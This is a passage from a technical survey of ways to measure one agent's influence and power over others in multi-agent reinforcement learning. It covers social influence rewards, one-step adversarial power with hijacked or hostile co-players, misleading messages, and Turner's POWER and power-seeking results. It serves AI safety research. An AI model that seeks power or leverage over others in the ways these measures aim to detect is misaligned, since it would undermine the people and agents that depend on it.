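Their two agents move around a circle and can sense only whether they are crossing something: the other agent, a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a fixed distance, or a stationary object. The influence reward depends on the mutual information between the pattern of crossings an agent creates by moving and the pattern it then observes while staying still. The impressionability reward depends on the mutual information between what the agent observes and what it then does. Both rewards are based on recent increases in mutual information.

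With both rewards, the agents spent most of their crossings on each other. To the researchers' surprise, the influence reward alone worked just as well. The agents took turns influencing each other, and an agent close enough to influence the other was also close enough to be influenced by it.

The result changed when only the first agent earned rewards for the second agent's position. In each episode, the first agent received a private signal that told it which half of the circle the second agent should be in. It earned 1 for every step the second agent spent there and lost 1 for every step in the other half. Without the mutual information rewards, the second agent did not cooperate. With both rewards, the first agent learned to lead it to the correct half by interacting with it. The first agent found this harder when the researchers removed the impressionability reward.

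One agent can therefore steer another for its own benefit if the second agent is rewarded for responding. However, the second agent had nothing to lose in the game, so the experiment shows influence that is useless to the listener within the game but does not show harm. Fernando and colleagues also note that their calculation is somewhat contrived. It counts only responses that follow closely in time and fit patterns they specified in advance.

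This also matters for Jaques and colleagues' first experiment. In the best Cleanup setting, the influenced agents also received the influence reward. That reward may partly explain their responsiveness, so it is unclear how much the purple agent's movements would have influenced them without it.

### Agents that always act the same way

The influence score is zero for an agent that never varies its behaviour. If the keeper in the earlier example walks towards the tree at every step, the picker's average response equals its response to walking (0.8), so the divergence between them is zero. The picker would still react strongly if the keeper stopped, but stopping has probability zero, so it doesn't affect the average.

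Average influence is also low for an agent that rarely varies its behaviour, such as the keeper that seldom rang the bell. But if the keeper walks on 99% of steps, the rare steps when it stands score 1.17 bits each, because standing moves the picker furthest from its usual behaviour. A high score on one step may therefore mean that the agent did something unusual.

This is a serious problem for detecting dominance. On the walled Harvest maps, an agent that stood in an entrance at every step could keep the others out for the whole game and score zero for influence. An agent that sometimes left the entrance would score higher, even though it would have less control over the others.

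One remedy is to weight all of the agent's possible actions equally, whether or not it ever takes them. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly samples alternatives from the actions available to the agent, so even an agent with a fixed habit can get a positive score. But the co-player may never have encountered those alternatives. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs, so a large reaction to one of these actions may be an artefact.

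### Effects that take several steps

The influence reward counts only an agent's effect on a co-player's action at the same step or the next one. In Harvest, an agent that eats the last apple in a patch can change where the others look for food for the rest of the episode, but it gets no influence reward for this if none of them reacts immediately.

Yu and colleagues measure influence over a longer period. They replace one agent's current action, use a learned model of the game to simulate the next few steps with everyone following their usual policies, and compare the teammates' resulting states, such as position and health, rather than their actions. They prove that if an action does not affect any teammate's state at the next step but does several steps later, a one-step score is zero, while a score that looks far enough ahead and gives that later step some weight is positive.

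They tested this by training cooperative teams with the score as an extra reward. In a predator-prey task, the full method reached a final return of 57.6, compared with 41.8 when the lookahead was limited to one step. On three StarCraft combat maps, the average win rate was 82.5% with a lookahead of one step, 88.8% with three and 68.2% with ten. Errors in the learned model build up over time, and at ten steps its predictions separated strong effects from weak ones no better than chance. An exact simulator would avoid this particular limit. These results show how well the score works as a training signal, so they are only indirect evidence of its accuracy as a measure.

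### Influence without a sign

In another test, Jaques and colleagues shut one agent in a box. A second agent could open the box or keep eating apples that never ran out. Agents that learned only from their own reward never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, and its influence score spiked when it did.

Locking the box could have scored just as highly because, as with the keeper's bell, the score does not depend on what the influence leads to. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes the reward as being for an agent's causal effect on others' actions "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets".

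The social influence reward does not distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, and later researchers have added this distinction in different ways. Yu and colleagues multiply their score by a factor between 0 and 1 that is higher when the team is doing better than expected. Removing this factor reduced the return in the predator-prey task from 57.6 to 47.3. The factor makes sense for a team with a shared reward, but it is the same for every agent, so it cannot show that one agent gained at another's expense.

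*PIMAEX* (2025) comes closer by multiplying an agent's influence on a co-player by the co-player's own reward. But the agent can still earn a positive score when it lowers that reward. If the keeper's action cuts the picker's reward from 10 to 4, the keeper can score positively for the harm because 4 is still positive. Detecting the loss requires comparing the 4 with the 10, which means measuring the keeper's influence on the picker's reward.

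## Influence on what other agents receive: one-step adversarial power

A keeper that can cut a picker's reward from 10 to 4 has the power to take away 6, whether or not it ever does. Li and Dennis based a measure called one-step adversarial power on this kind of comparison. It is the return an agent expects if everyone follows their current policies, minus the return it would expect if one co-player acted against it for a single step. This measure depends on how much the agent stands to lose, unlike action influence, which depends on how much a co-player's behaviour changes.

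### The worst thing a co-player could do next

Call the agent whose reward is at stake i and its co-player j. In state s, with policies π, j's power over i is

power(i, j | s, π) = r + E[U_i(s′, π)] − min_a ( r_a + E[U_i(s′_a, π)] ).

Here r is i's reward at this step, s′ is the next state, and U_i is i's expected return from that state on. The symbols r_a and s′_a stand for the reward and next state if j takes action a instead of following its policy. To calculate the measure, an experimenter lets all agents act as usual from s and records i's expected return. The experimenter then goes back to s, makes j take each of its possible actions in turn while the other agents act as before, and records i's lowest expected return. After the altered step, j returns to its usual policy.

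Li and Dennis use a small game to explain what the measure leaves out. One agent chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and each cell lists the row agent's reward and then the column agent's.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, −10 | 3, −9 | 3, −8 |
| Y | 2, −10 | 2, −9 | 2, −8 |
| Z | 1, −10 | 1, −9 | 1, −8 |

The column agent always loses at least 8, but the row agent cannot change the size of that loss. If the column agent plays Z, the row agent's power over it is −8 − (−8) = 0. More generally, if every action available to j makes i lose 10, j has no power over i, because the measure compares j's actions only with one another and not with a game without j. That seems right if we want to know whether j could make things worse for i.

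However, the measure counts only the further harm a co-player could do, so it also gives zero to a co-player that is already doing its worst. If the keeper always cuts the picker's reward to 4, the current return and the worst return are the same, although the keeper could restore the 10 at any time. Karlsson's highest-minus-lowest measure would give 6 whether the keeper cuts the reward or leaves it at 10.

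### The Attack-Defense game

Li and Dennis wanted agents to avoid situations in which others had a lot of power over them. They therefore gave each agent the objective

U = U_task − λ · (the sum of others' power over it at each step),

where U_task is the ordinary return and λ is a weight the designer chooses. Their Attack-Defense game lasts one step and shows the trade-off. Both agents have the same choices and payoffs, so the table gives only the row agent's reward:

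| Row agent's action | Column agent plays X | Column agent plays Y | Column agent plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (risky) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y (safe) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z (attack) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the column agent's policy is to play X. If the row agent also plays X, it earns 3, but the column agent could switch to Z and leave it with nothing, so the column agent's power over it is 3. If the row agent plays Y, it earns 2 whatever the column agent plays, so the column agent's power over it is 0. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so the safe action, Y, is better once λ exceeds 1/3.

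The column agent has the same actions in both cases, but its power is 3 in one and 0 in the other. The measure therefore depends partly on how exposed the victim is, as dangerous leverage does.

In a larger version of the game, an agent can buy protection in stages:

| Action | Usual reward | Reward under attack | Power over the agent | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
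| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

With more than two agents, the measure needs a rule for combining the co-players' separate powers. Li and Dennis used the mean and left the choice open for future work. Their Coin Division game shows why the choice matters. A divider places five coins in bins that each belong to a particular group of agents. If everyone in the group accepts, each member receives the number of coins in the bin times the size of the group. If anyone refuses, the coins in that bin are lost. The other agents accept 90% of the time.

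Suppose the divider puts all five coins in a bin it shares with one partner. Its expected reward is 5 × 2 × 0.9 = 9, and that partner could take all of it away. Averaged over the divider's three co-players, the power over it is 3. If the divider instead splits the coins between bins it shares with two different partners, its expected reward and the average power over it stay the same, but neither partner can take away all of the reward. The mean therefore doesn't distinguish concentrated power from power that is spread out, which is a drawback for a measure meant to discourage single points of failure.

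### An adversary that sometimes takes control

Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, though agents may have to randomise. The theorem doesn't apply directly when agents care about power, because the penalty depends on the agents' policies as well as on what happens in the game. Li and Dennis avoided this problem by constructing a second game in which the penalty becomes an ordinary risk.

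At the start of this second game, chance picks one agent, the only one that will be rewarded. With probability p, chance also picks a time step and a co-player, and at that step an adversary chooses the co-player's action so as to minimise the rewarded agent's return. For a game with one step, the agent's expected return is

(1 − p) · U_task + p · U_worst = U_task − p · (U_task − U_worst).

The bracket on the right is one-step adversarial power, so an agent that faces a takeover with probability p has the same objective as one penalized with weight λ = p. In the Attack-Defense game, X is worth 3(1 − p) and Y is worth 2, so the agent is again indifferent at p = 1/3. The second game is an ordinary finite game, so it has an equilibrium, and the same policies form an equilibrium of the original game with the penalty.

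The theorem sets p equal to λ for games of any length, but this doesn't match the paper's definition of the game. If the adversary acts at one step chosen at random from T, each step's power has a weight of only p/T. Since p cannot exceed 1, the argument works only for weights up to 1/T. One experiment uses λ = 0.25 over 105 steps, which would require p to be about 26. An equilibrium may well exist at such weights, but this argument doesn't prove it.

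The penalty also has to apply in every state, including those the agents normally never reach. If it applied only at the start, agents would plan for one deviation and then ignore power. After one member of a team failed, the rest would go back to a fragile assembly line and rely more on their partners, even though one had just proved unreliable.

### Soup and explosions

Li and Dennis tried two training methods. Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) has an adversary take over a co-player's action with probability λ at each step, so that agents learn from being attacked. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) calculates the power over an agent at each step and subtracts λ times it from the agent's reward. PRIM needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action. In the small games, both methods found the best action at every value of λ that Li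 and Dennis tried between 0 and 1.

They then used a version of Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook soup on a grid and share the reward. One agent can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The agents share a pot in the middle, and each has a private pot further away. Neither agent can take an ingredient out of a pot.

In 105 steps, the agents can make nine soups if one uses the shared pot and the other its private pot, eight if both use private pots, or seven if they form an assembly line at the shared pot. In the nine-soup arrangement, though, the tomato agent has to walk past the shared pot and could drop a tomato into its partner's onion soup.

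In a variant called Explosion, mixing the ingredients causes a blast that costs 100,000. The researchers set λ to 0.25 in the ordinary game and 0.0001 in Explosion. The averages over five runs were:

| Game | Training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
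| Explosion | Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosion | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the ordinary game, both methods reduced the task reward by about 10%. PRIM reduced the power over each agent by about 60%, and SBPR reduced it by 45% for one agent and 65% for the other. The power figures are summed over the whole episode, so they can exceed the total reward. A soup that a partner could spoil at ten different steps counts ten times, so a power of 217 does not mean an agent could lose 217 in reward.

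The researchers tested what happened when a partner left its policy by trying each of the partner's actions at each step and playing out the rest of the episode. With task reward alone, or with SBPR, one wrong ingredient could set off an explosion. With PRIM, the power over each agent added up to less than 140, so no single bad action at any step would have caused one. These tests covered only single-step departures, and the researchers did not test PRIM's agents against a partner that stayed hostile.

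SBPR worked poorly in Explosion because takeovers were rare. At a probability of 0.0001 per step, an agent would experience a takeover about once every 95 episodes. The researchers had expected SBPR to fail and thought it did better than that, but it needed a lot of tuning. Depending on the settings, the agents either ignored power altogether or settled on an assembly line that was safe but slow.

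### Misleading messages and longer attacks

Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024), in *The Power in Communication*, applied Li and Dennis's measure to teams whose members send each other messages. They describe power more generally, as the gap between an agent's return under current policies and its return if the others take adversarial actions for k steps. Setting k = 1 gives Li and Dennis's measure. Their experiments used k = 1, and they list training adversaries for longer attacks as a remaining challenge, so their results do not show how well a many-step measure works.

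They introduced a version for messages. It compares the return an agent expects after the message it received with the return it would expect after the most harmful message the sender could have sent. They penalised this difference during training to make agents less dependent on what others told them.

In one test, a blue agent has to decide whether to open its door immediately or wait for a red agent to open another. A messenger tells it whether the red agent is friendly. With honest messages and a friendly partner, the blue agent earned 1.0 by opening its door immediately. Against a hostile red team that controlled the messages, agents trained without the penalty earned 0.368 and those trained with it earned 0.497, almost the same as the 0.499 earned by agents trained against hostile messages. But the penalty lowered reward during training, when the penalised agent earned only 0.464.

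In the other test, three predators searched a small grid for their prey. Agents that had trained with constant communication always succeeded in the cooperative game. Their success rate fell to 84% when communication was switched off, and to zero when it was left on but the predators had to compete. With the penalty, agents succeeded every time in all three conditions. Losing the messages seems to have done fairly little harm, so a test that only cuts the channel could badly underestimate a sender's power.

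Piazza and colleagues also note that measuring one co-player at a time may miss the power of a coalition. Several messages might each be harmless alone but mislead an agent when they arrive together.

### Expected effects

Other researchers compare what a co-player does with what it usually does, not with the worst it could do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, defined the value of interaction, which measures how agent 1 affects agent 2's expected return. For a single step it is

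r₂(s, a) − r₂(s₂, a₂) + γ · [ 1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s, a) ] · V₂(s′).

The first two terms compare agent 2's reward under agent 1's current action with its average reward over agent 1's usual actions. The bracket is positive if agent 1 has made agent 2's next state more likely than usual, and V₂ is the value of that state to agent 2. Suppose agent 2 can pass through a door only while agent 1 stands on a switch, and agent 1 stands there half the time. When agent 1 is on the switch, agent 2's chance of getting through is 1 instead of the usual 0.5. The bracket is therefore 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5, and the score includes half the discounted value of being on the other side.

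Because the formula depends on rewards, it can separate useful influence from useless influence. Wang and colleagues tested this in a maze where switches opened three doors but only one room contained a reward. They trained some agents to seek out places where they could affect each other's movements, as measured by mutual information. After 7,400 updates, mutual information was still about equally high at all three doors, while the value of interaction was high only at the door that led to the reward. Agents trained on the value of interaction also performed better. In this version, "reward" includes a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so early in training the value of interaction was noisy and partly reflected that bonus.

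Like the influence reward, the value of interaction misses the power of agents that always act the same way. If agent 1 never leaves the switch, it scores zero, although agent 2 depends on it completely. Gains and losses can also cancel out. If agent 1 gives agent 2 a reward of 10 half the time and 4 the other half, the effects on immediate reward are +3 and −3, which average to zero. One-step adversarial power is 3 in this case, and 6 if agent 1 always gives 10 but could give 4.

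The two papers also treat dependence in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues reward an agent for going where its partner needs it. Li and Dennis would penalise the partner for that dependence, because an agent holding down a switch the partner relies on can step off it.

Another option is to replace an agent's actions with random ones. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (2024) defines importance as the resulting change in the team's reward. In the Attack-Defense game, an agent playing X receives an average of 2 when its partner picks at random, which is a loss of 1, whereas the worst-case loss is 3.

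The choice of comparison can change which agent seems most important. *Agents that Matter* (2026) tested this by removing or replacing agents in teams of language models. In every team with an orchestrator, removing it lowered the success rate more than removing any other agent, by an estimated 0.16 to 0.34. But for most agents, replacing the model with GPT-OSS-120B changed the success rate little, which suggests that a team can need an agent's role without needing the particular model that fills it.

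### Slow takeovers

A single step is often too short for an agent to do any damage. Suppose an agent has to reset a pump, and if it misses three steps in a row, the field floods and its partner loses 50 reward. If the agent normally resets the pump at every step, missing one step does no harm because the agent resets the pump at the next. Its one-step adversarial power is therefore zero at every step, even though it could flood the field by missing three in a row.

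The power is 50 in the state where the agent has already missed two steps, but the agents never reach that state under their usual policies. The penalty covers such states in principle, and Li and Dennis helped training reach them by starting some episodes from random states. Someone who calculated power only along the agents' usual path would still find none.

Harm that builds up evenly is less of a problem. If each step without cleaning in Cleanup reduced the others' harvest by 0.01 apples, the total loss over a 1,000-step episode would be 10 apples. Harm with a threshold requires a longer attack, and the evaluator has to guess how long. A two-step measure still gives zero for the pump. The compute needed to try every sequence of actions also grows quickly with the number of steps. With six actions per step, as in Overcooked, there are 216 sequences for three steps and about 60 million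 for ten.

### The units are rewards

One-step adversarial power is measured in units of reward, which designers choose. Agents trained on task reward alone scored 217 in the ordinary soup game and 139,950 in Explosion, mostly because the researchers set the penalty for an explosion at 100,000. We can't use the two figures to judge how much more dangerous a partner is in one game than in the other unless we assume that the designers' numbers reflect real harm.

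Dividing by the victim's return would turn the loss into a fraction, but this fails when returns are zero or negative. The fraction would also change if the designer added the same bonus to every reward, even though nobody's power had changed. Comparing power over different agents is harder, because a loss of 5 may matter far more to one agent than to another. Li and Dennis avoided this problem in Overcooked because both agents had the same reward. Their theorem also covers games where agents' interests differ, but their Overcooked experiments did not include any.

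### Victims that cannot change their policy

The calculation holds the victim's policy fixed. The victim can respond to the new state only as that policy already specifies, and it cannot learn that its partner has become hostile. In the Attack-Defense game, the measure equals 3 for an agent that plays X. If the agent knew the attack was coming, it would play Y and earn 2, so its unavoidable loss is only 1.

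Learning can also make things worse for an agent, so the measure does not always overstate the danger to an agent that learns. *The Price of Paranoia* (2026) studies the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each catch a hare alone. If a successful stag hunt is worth 4, a hare 3 and hunting a stag alone 0, hunting the stag makes sense only if the partner is at least 75% likely to join in. An agent that is barely above this threshold may mistake a few random defections for a lasting change and switch to hares. The paper shows that an ordinary gradient learner then never switches back. When a defection triggers this switch, the agent loses 4 immediately and then 1 at every later step. Li and Dennis's measure holds policies fixed, so it would include only the 4.

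### How likely is the worst case?

In the Attack-Defense game, attacking also lowers the attacker's own reward. Whatever the other agent does, the attacker earns 0 from Z and would have earned 2 from Y. A partner that maximizes its own reward would therefore never attack.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, including Dennis, 2025) addresses this problem by restricting an attacker to policies that would be a best response to some policy its partner might have. In the Attack-Defense game, this rules out Z and reduces the power over an agent that plays X from 3 to 0.

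Without this restriction, the worst case can be uninformative. In a game where two agents earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour, an unrestricted attacker collected nothing and every victim scored zero regardless of how it was trained, which shows only that the task requires both agents. A restricted attacker can still greatly reduce a victim's score. In one Overcooked kitchen, a fixed policy earned 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with a restricted attacker. The attacker walked counterclockwise, which was a sensible way to play, but the victim's policy relied on its partner going clockwise.

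Whether the restriction is appropriate depends on the threat. Li and Dennis were concerned about faults and hijacked agents as well as changed incentives, and a broken robot might drop a tomato in the soup even if it has no incentive to. In training, λ can account for how unlikely an attack is, but the power score itself doesn't include that probability.

It may be better to report both the loss an attack caused and the loss it could have caused. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) considers a hidden group of agents that can replace its own members' planned actions throughout an episode. It divides a policy's shortfall into the loss under the attack that occurred and a "response gap", which is how far that attack was from the worst possible one. A team that survived a weak attack could have a small loss and a large response gap.

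### A practical measure

Li and Dennis wanted a measure that agents could calculate and reduce during training, and did "not aim to find the most proper or most general definition of power". They list other definitions and attacks lasting several steps as future work. This is a good defence of the measure as a training penalty, which only has to push agents away from fragile arrangements, as PRIM did in Explosion. It is a weaker defence of the measure as a safety test, because a score of zero could lead someone to trust the agent that runs the pump.

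## POWER in one-shot games: when one agent's gain is another's loss

Calculating one-step adversarial power requires knowing the victim's reward function and assuming that the victim keeps to its policy. POWER, which averages over many possible goals, requires neither. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defined it for an agent alone in its environment, so it measures the agent's power to achieve goals, not its power over others. A later extension added other agents.

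### POWER for a single agent

A Markov game with one agent is called a Markov decision process. Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and let V*_R(s, γ) be the highest return the agent can get starting from s. Turner and colleagues treat each reward function R as a possible goal, so the obvious first measure of power is the average of V*_R(s, γ) over a distribution of reward functions.

That average has two faults. It includes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent is stuck in a dead end. Its average return is 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 5 for γ = 0.9 and 50 for γ = 0.99, although it has no choices in either case. The final definition corrects both faults:

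POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

In the dead end, V* − R equals γR/(1 − γ). The factor in front cancels everything except R, so POWER is 1/2 for any γ. If the agent can also move to a second state and stay there, it picks the better of the two, and POWER rises to 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If it can visit the second state but must come straight back, POWER is about 0.59 for γ = 0.9.

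These scores depend on the distribution of goals. If only the dead end ever carries a reward, it gets the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore considered every way of swapping rewards between states. They proved that if one state offers a copy of another's options, and possibly more, then at least as many of the swapped distributions give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

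POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but as Turner and colleagues point out, it seems wrong to conclude that a person has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an agent can end in any of five states, but reaching two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, its score is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

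Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they wrote that they did not yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others.

### Other agents' strategies as part of the situation

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends the measure to games in which all players act once, at the same time. It uses Bayesian games, where each player i has a private type t_i that determines its goal. The types are drawn at random from a distribution that all the players know. A player's strategy gives the probability of each action for each of its possible types.

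Let σ stand for everyone's strategies and σ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. If player i has type t_i and takes action a_i, its expected reward is f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ), which averages over what the others might want and do. Then

POWER_i(σ) = E[ max over a_i of f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ) ],

where the expectation is over i's types. To calculate it, an experimenter fixes what everyone else does, finds i's best action for each goal it might have, and averages the results. Player i's own strategy does not appear in the formula, so playing better does not change a player's own POWER.

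Turner says in a comment on the post that he first thought power might be the ability to enforce one's will "even against the best efforts of the other players". Everyone else would then minimise the agent's reward, whatever its goal. He decided this wasn't quite right. POWER in a Markov decision process depends on the agent's current state, and he came to see the other players' strategies as the equivalent of that state in a one-shot game. Stavrianos adds that teammates are rarely perfectly for or against someone, and that people mostly pursue their own partly conflicting goals.

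A one-round version of the gate game shows a benefit and a drawback of this choice. Suppose the picker is equally likely to want an apple, which is worth 1 if the gate is open, or a rest, which is always worth 1. The picker's POWER is 1 if the keeper's strategy is to leave the gate open and 0.5 if the keeper shuts it. The version Turner rejected gives 0.5 in both cases, so it does not reflect how the keeper behaves. But a picker with a POWER of 1 looks secure even though the keeper could halve that score by shutting the gate. The difference between the two versions measures the keeper's hold over the picker, so it would make sense to calculate both when trying to detect dangerous leverage.

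### The constant-sum theorem

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number c in every outcome. Stavrianos and Turner proved that the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and that it equals c exactly when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The proof takes five steps:

1. Fix everyone's strategies. For a given type, player i's expected reward is an average of f_i over the actions its strategy uses.
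2. An average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it, so i's best action earns at least as much as its strategy does.
3. Averaging over types, POWER_i is at least i's expected reward.
4. Add this up over all players. The expected rewards sum to c, so the POWER sums to at least c.
5. The two sums are equal only if no player has a gap between its POWER and its expected reward. That means every player is already making a best response for every type it might have, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

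Each player's gap is the amount it could gain by changing only its own strategy. The total POWER therefore exceeds c by the sum of these gains, and this excess measures how far the players are from equilibrium.

Matching pennies is the simplest example. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the other player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so c = 0. Each player has only one possible goal, so we don't need to average over goals.

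| Strategies | Matcher's POWER | Other player's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mix evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matcher always shows heads, other mixes evenly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When both players show heads and tails with equal probability, neither can earn more than 0 on average by changing strategy. This is the game's only equilibrium. When both always show heads, the matcher earns 1 by staying with heads, and the other player could earn 1 by switching to tails. In general, if the two players show heads with probabilities p and q, the most each could earn on average against the other's strategy adds up to |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|.

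In the last row, the other player loses every round but has as much POWER as the matcher. That seems right for a measure of leverage, because that player could stop losing by turning its coin over. Li and Dennis's measure holds the victim's policy fixed, so it leaves out this option.

### How scarce is power?

Stavrianos and Turner present the theorem as a first case of "power-scarcity", the principle that one player tends to gain POWER at another's expense. They suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them, which would fit the idea that agents fight over resources only once they are advanced enough.

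The theorem fixes the players' total POWER at equilibrium, but it doesn't show that one player gains POWER by taking it from another. In a two-player constant-sum game, each player gets the same expected reward at every equilibrium, so POWER can't shift between them from one equilibrium to another unless the game changes. Off equilibrium, one player can gain POWER without the other losing any. If both players are choosing heads and tails with equal probability and the matcher switches to always showing heads, the other player's POWER rises from 0 to 1 while the matcher's stays at 0.

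The constant-sum condition also limits how much the players' goals can vary, which leaves little to average over. In a two-player game, each player wants exactly the reverse of what the other wants. If their types are independent, neither player's goal can vary at all, because a change in one player's rewards would require an offsetting change in the other's. At any Nash equilibrium, whether or not the game is constant-sum, a player's POWER equals its expected reward, so measuring POWER adds little to a record of the players' rewards.

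Outside constant-sum games, power isn't always scarce. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but each is so deferential that they would go along with anything else a friend suggested. So each friend can bring about any order with certainty, given how the others would respond. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, and he leaves the formal conditions for future work.

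Stavrianos and Turner suspected that if all players had identical rewards, the sum of their POWER would be the same as if everyone did exactly what each player wanted. This holds if the players coordinate on the best outcome, but it can fail even at an equilibrium. Suppose two agents each get 2 if both go left, 1 if both go right, and 0 otherwise. If both go right, neither can do better by changing alone, so each has a POWER of 1, but each would have 2 if the other did what it wanted. When a commenter asked whether scarcity held beyond constant-sum games, Stavrianos said that this was a conjecture and that they had proved only limiting cases.

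Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, objected that the theorem was obvious, because playing better in a zero-sum game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. He did not think the formalism added any insight. Turner replied that the theorem hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected the total to be constant whatever the players did, and he didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. He also valued a proof that used the same notion of power as the single-agent results. Shimi then reread the theorem and suggested that Turner had at first thought of POWER as whether a player will win, whereas it measures how well the player could do if everything else stayed fixed. Shimi had missed this point on his first reading, and it made him a bit more excited about the formalism.

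Shimi seems right that the direction of the effect is unsurprising. The exact size of the excess is more useful, and Turner's first guess at it was wrong. Shimi also pointed out a practical difficulty, which is that an observer must work out everyone else's strategies before calculating POWER.

Daniel Kokotajlo, also commenting on the post, was bothered that total POWER rises when everyone plays worse. He suggested "useful power", a player's share of the total, so that a general loss of skill would not make everyone look more powerful. Turner thought forcing the total into a fixed sum was misleading, because the total really does vary. The share is also undefined in matching pennies, where it is 0/0 at equilibrium.

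Turner left out the power an agent gains by committing to a strategy, which matters for leverage. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver is convinced that the other will tear off the steering wheel, that driver has to swerve. Turner called this an intriguing problem but out of scope. POWER reflects the result, since the best reward for a driver facing someone who won't swerve is low. But it takes the strategies as given, so it does not show that one driver's commitment made the other swerve.

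### IMPACT

In *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, Stavrianos also proposed a measure of how much a particular action changes an outcome. He describes the measure as his own unreviewed work. He represents the game as a network of variables, with arrows showing what each variable depends on. An action's IMPACT is the change in the expected outcome when we learn which action the player took, given that we already knew the information the player was acting on.

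If everyone in a group flips a coin and the outcome is the number of heads, each head has an IMPACT of +0.5 and each tail −0.5. If the group wins only when the number of heads is odd, no single coin has any IMPACT, because whichever way it lands, the other coins leave the chance of winning at one half. If a referee flips a coin, everyone shouts the result, and the group wins on heads, only the referee's coin has IMPACT, because shouting "heads" is correlated with winning but doesn't cause it.

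Under IMPACT's own scarcity theorem, the variances of all the IMPACTs add up to at most the variance of the outcome. If the outcome is the number of heads among n coins, each coin contributes 1/4 and the total is n/4, which equals the outcome's variance. In the odd-heads game, the IMPACTs add up to zero even though the coins determine who wins.

Unlike POWER, IMPACT can directly measure a player's power over another player, using the other player's reward as the outcome. It also has a sign, so it can distinguish help from harm. But an action that follows with certainty from the player's information has an IMPACT of zero, so a keeper that always shuts the gate scores zero, as it does under the social influence reward. After a question from Turner, Stavrianos came to suspect that IMPACT was analogous to the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a group's total among its members according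 to their contributions.

### Options that power cannot rank

POWER assigns a number to every situation, so it can rank any two of them. Tarsney's results suggest that some of these rankings depend entirely on the choice of goals. He studies an agent that faces a tree of choices and chance events and ends up with one of finitely many outcomes. From any given point in the tree, the agent can achieve a set of lotteries (probability distributions over the outcomes). Roughly, the agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

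Tarsney asks which ways of comparing power predict an agent's choices when nothing is known about its goals. He assumes the agent's utilities come from a probability distribution that does not favour any outcome over another, does not rule out any pattern of utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. A comparison counts as strictly convergent if, under every such distribution, the agent is more likely to choose the option with more power.

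Some comparisons pass this test. If one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it expands the other option's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney also allows outcomes to be swapped, since the ability to secure one outcome should count as much as the ability to secure another. With swaps allowed, an option with strictly more lotteries is no longer guaranteed to be the more likely choice, but an option that expands the range in every direction still is.

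All these comparisons leave many pairs of options unranked, and Tarsney proves that no convergent comparison can rank every pair. His proof uses two options, which are easiest to follow with four outcomes. With the first, the agent can rule out one outcome and then gets each of the other three with probability 1/3. With the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the others have probability 1/6 each. The best expected utilities are:

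| The agent's utilities | Rule one out | Raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Independent and uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

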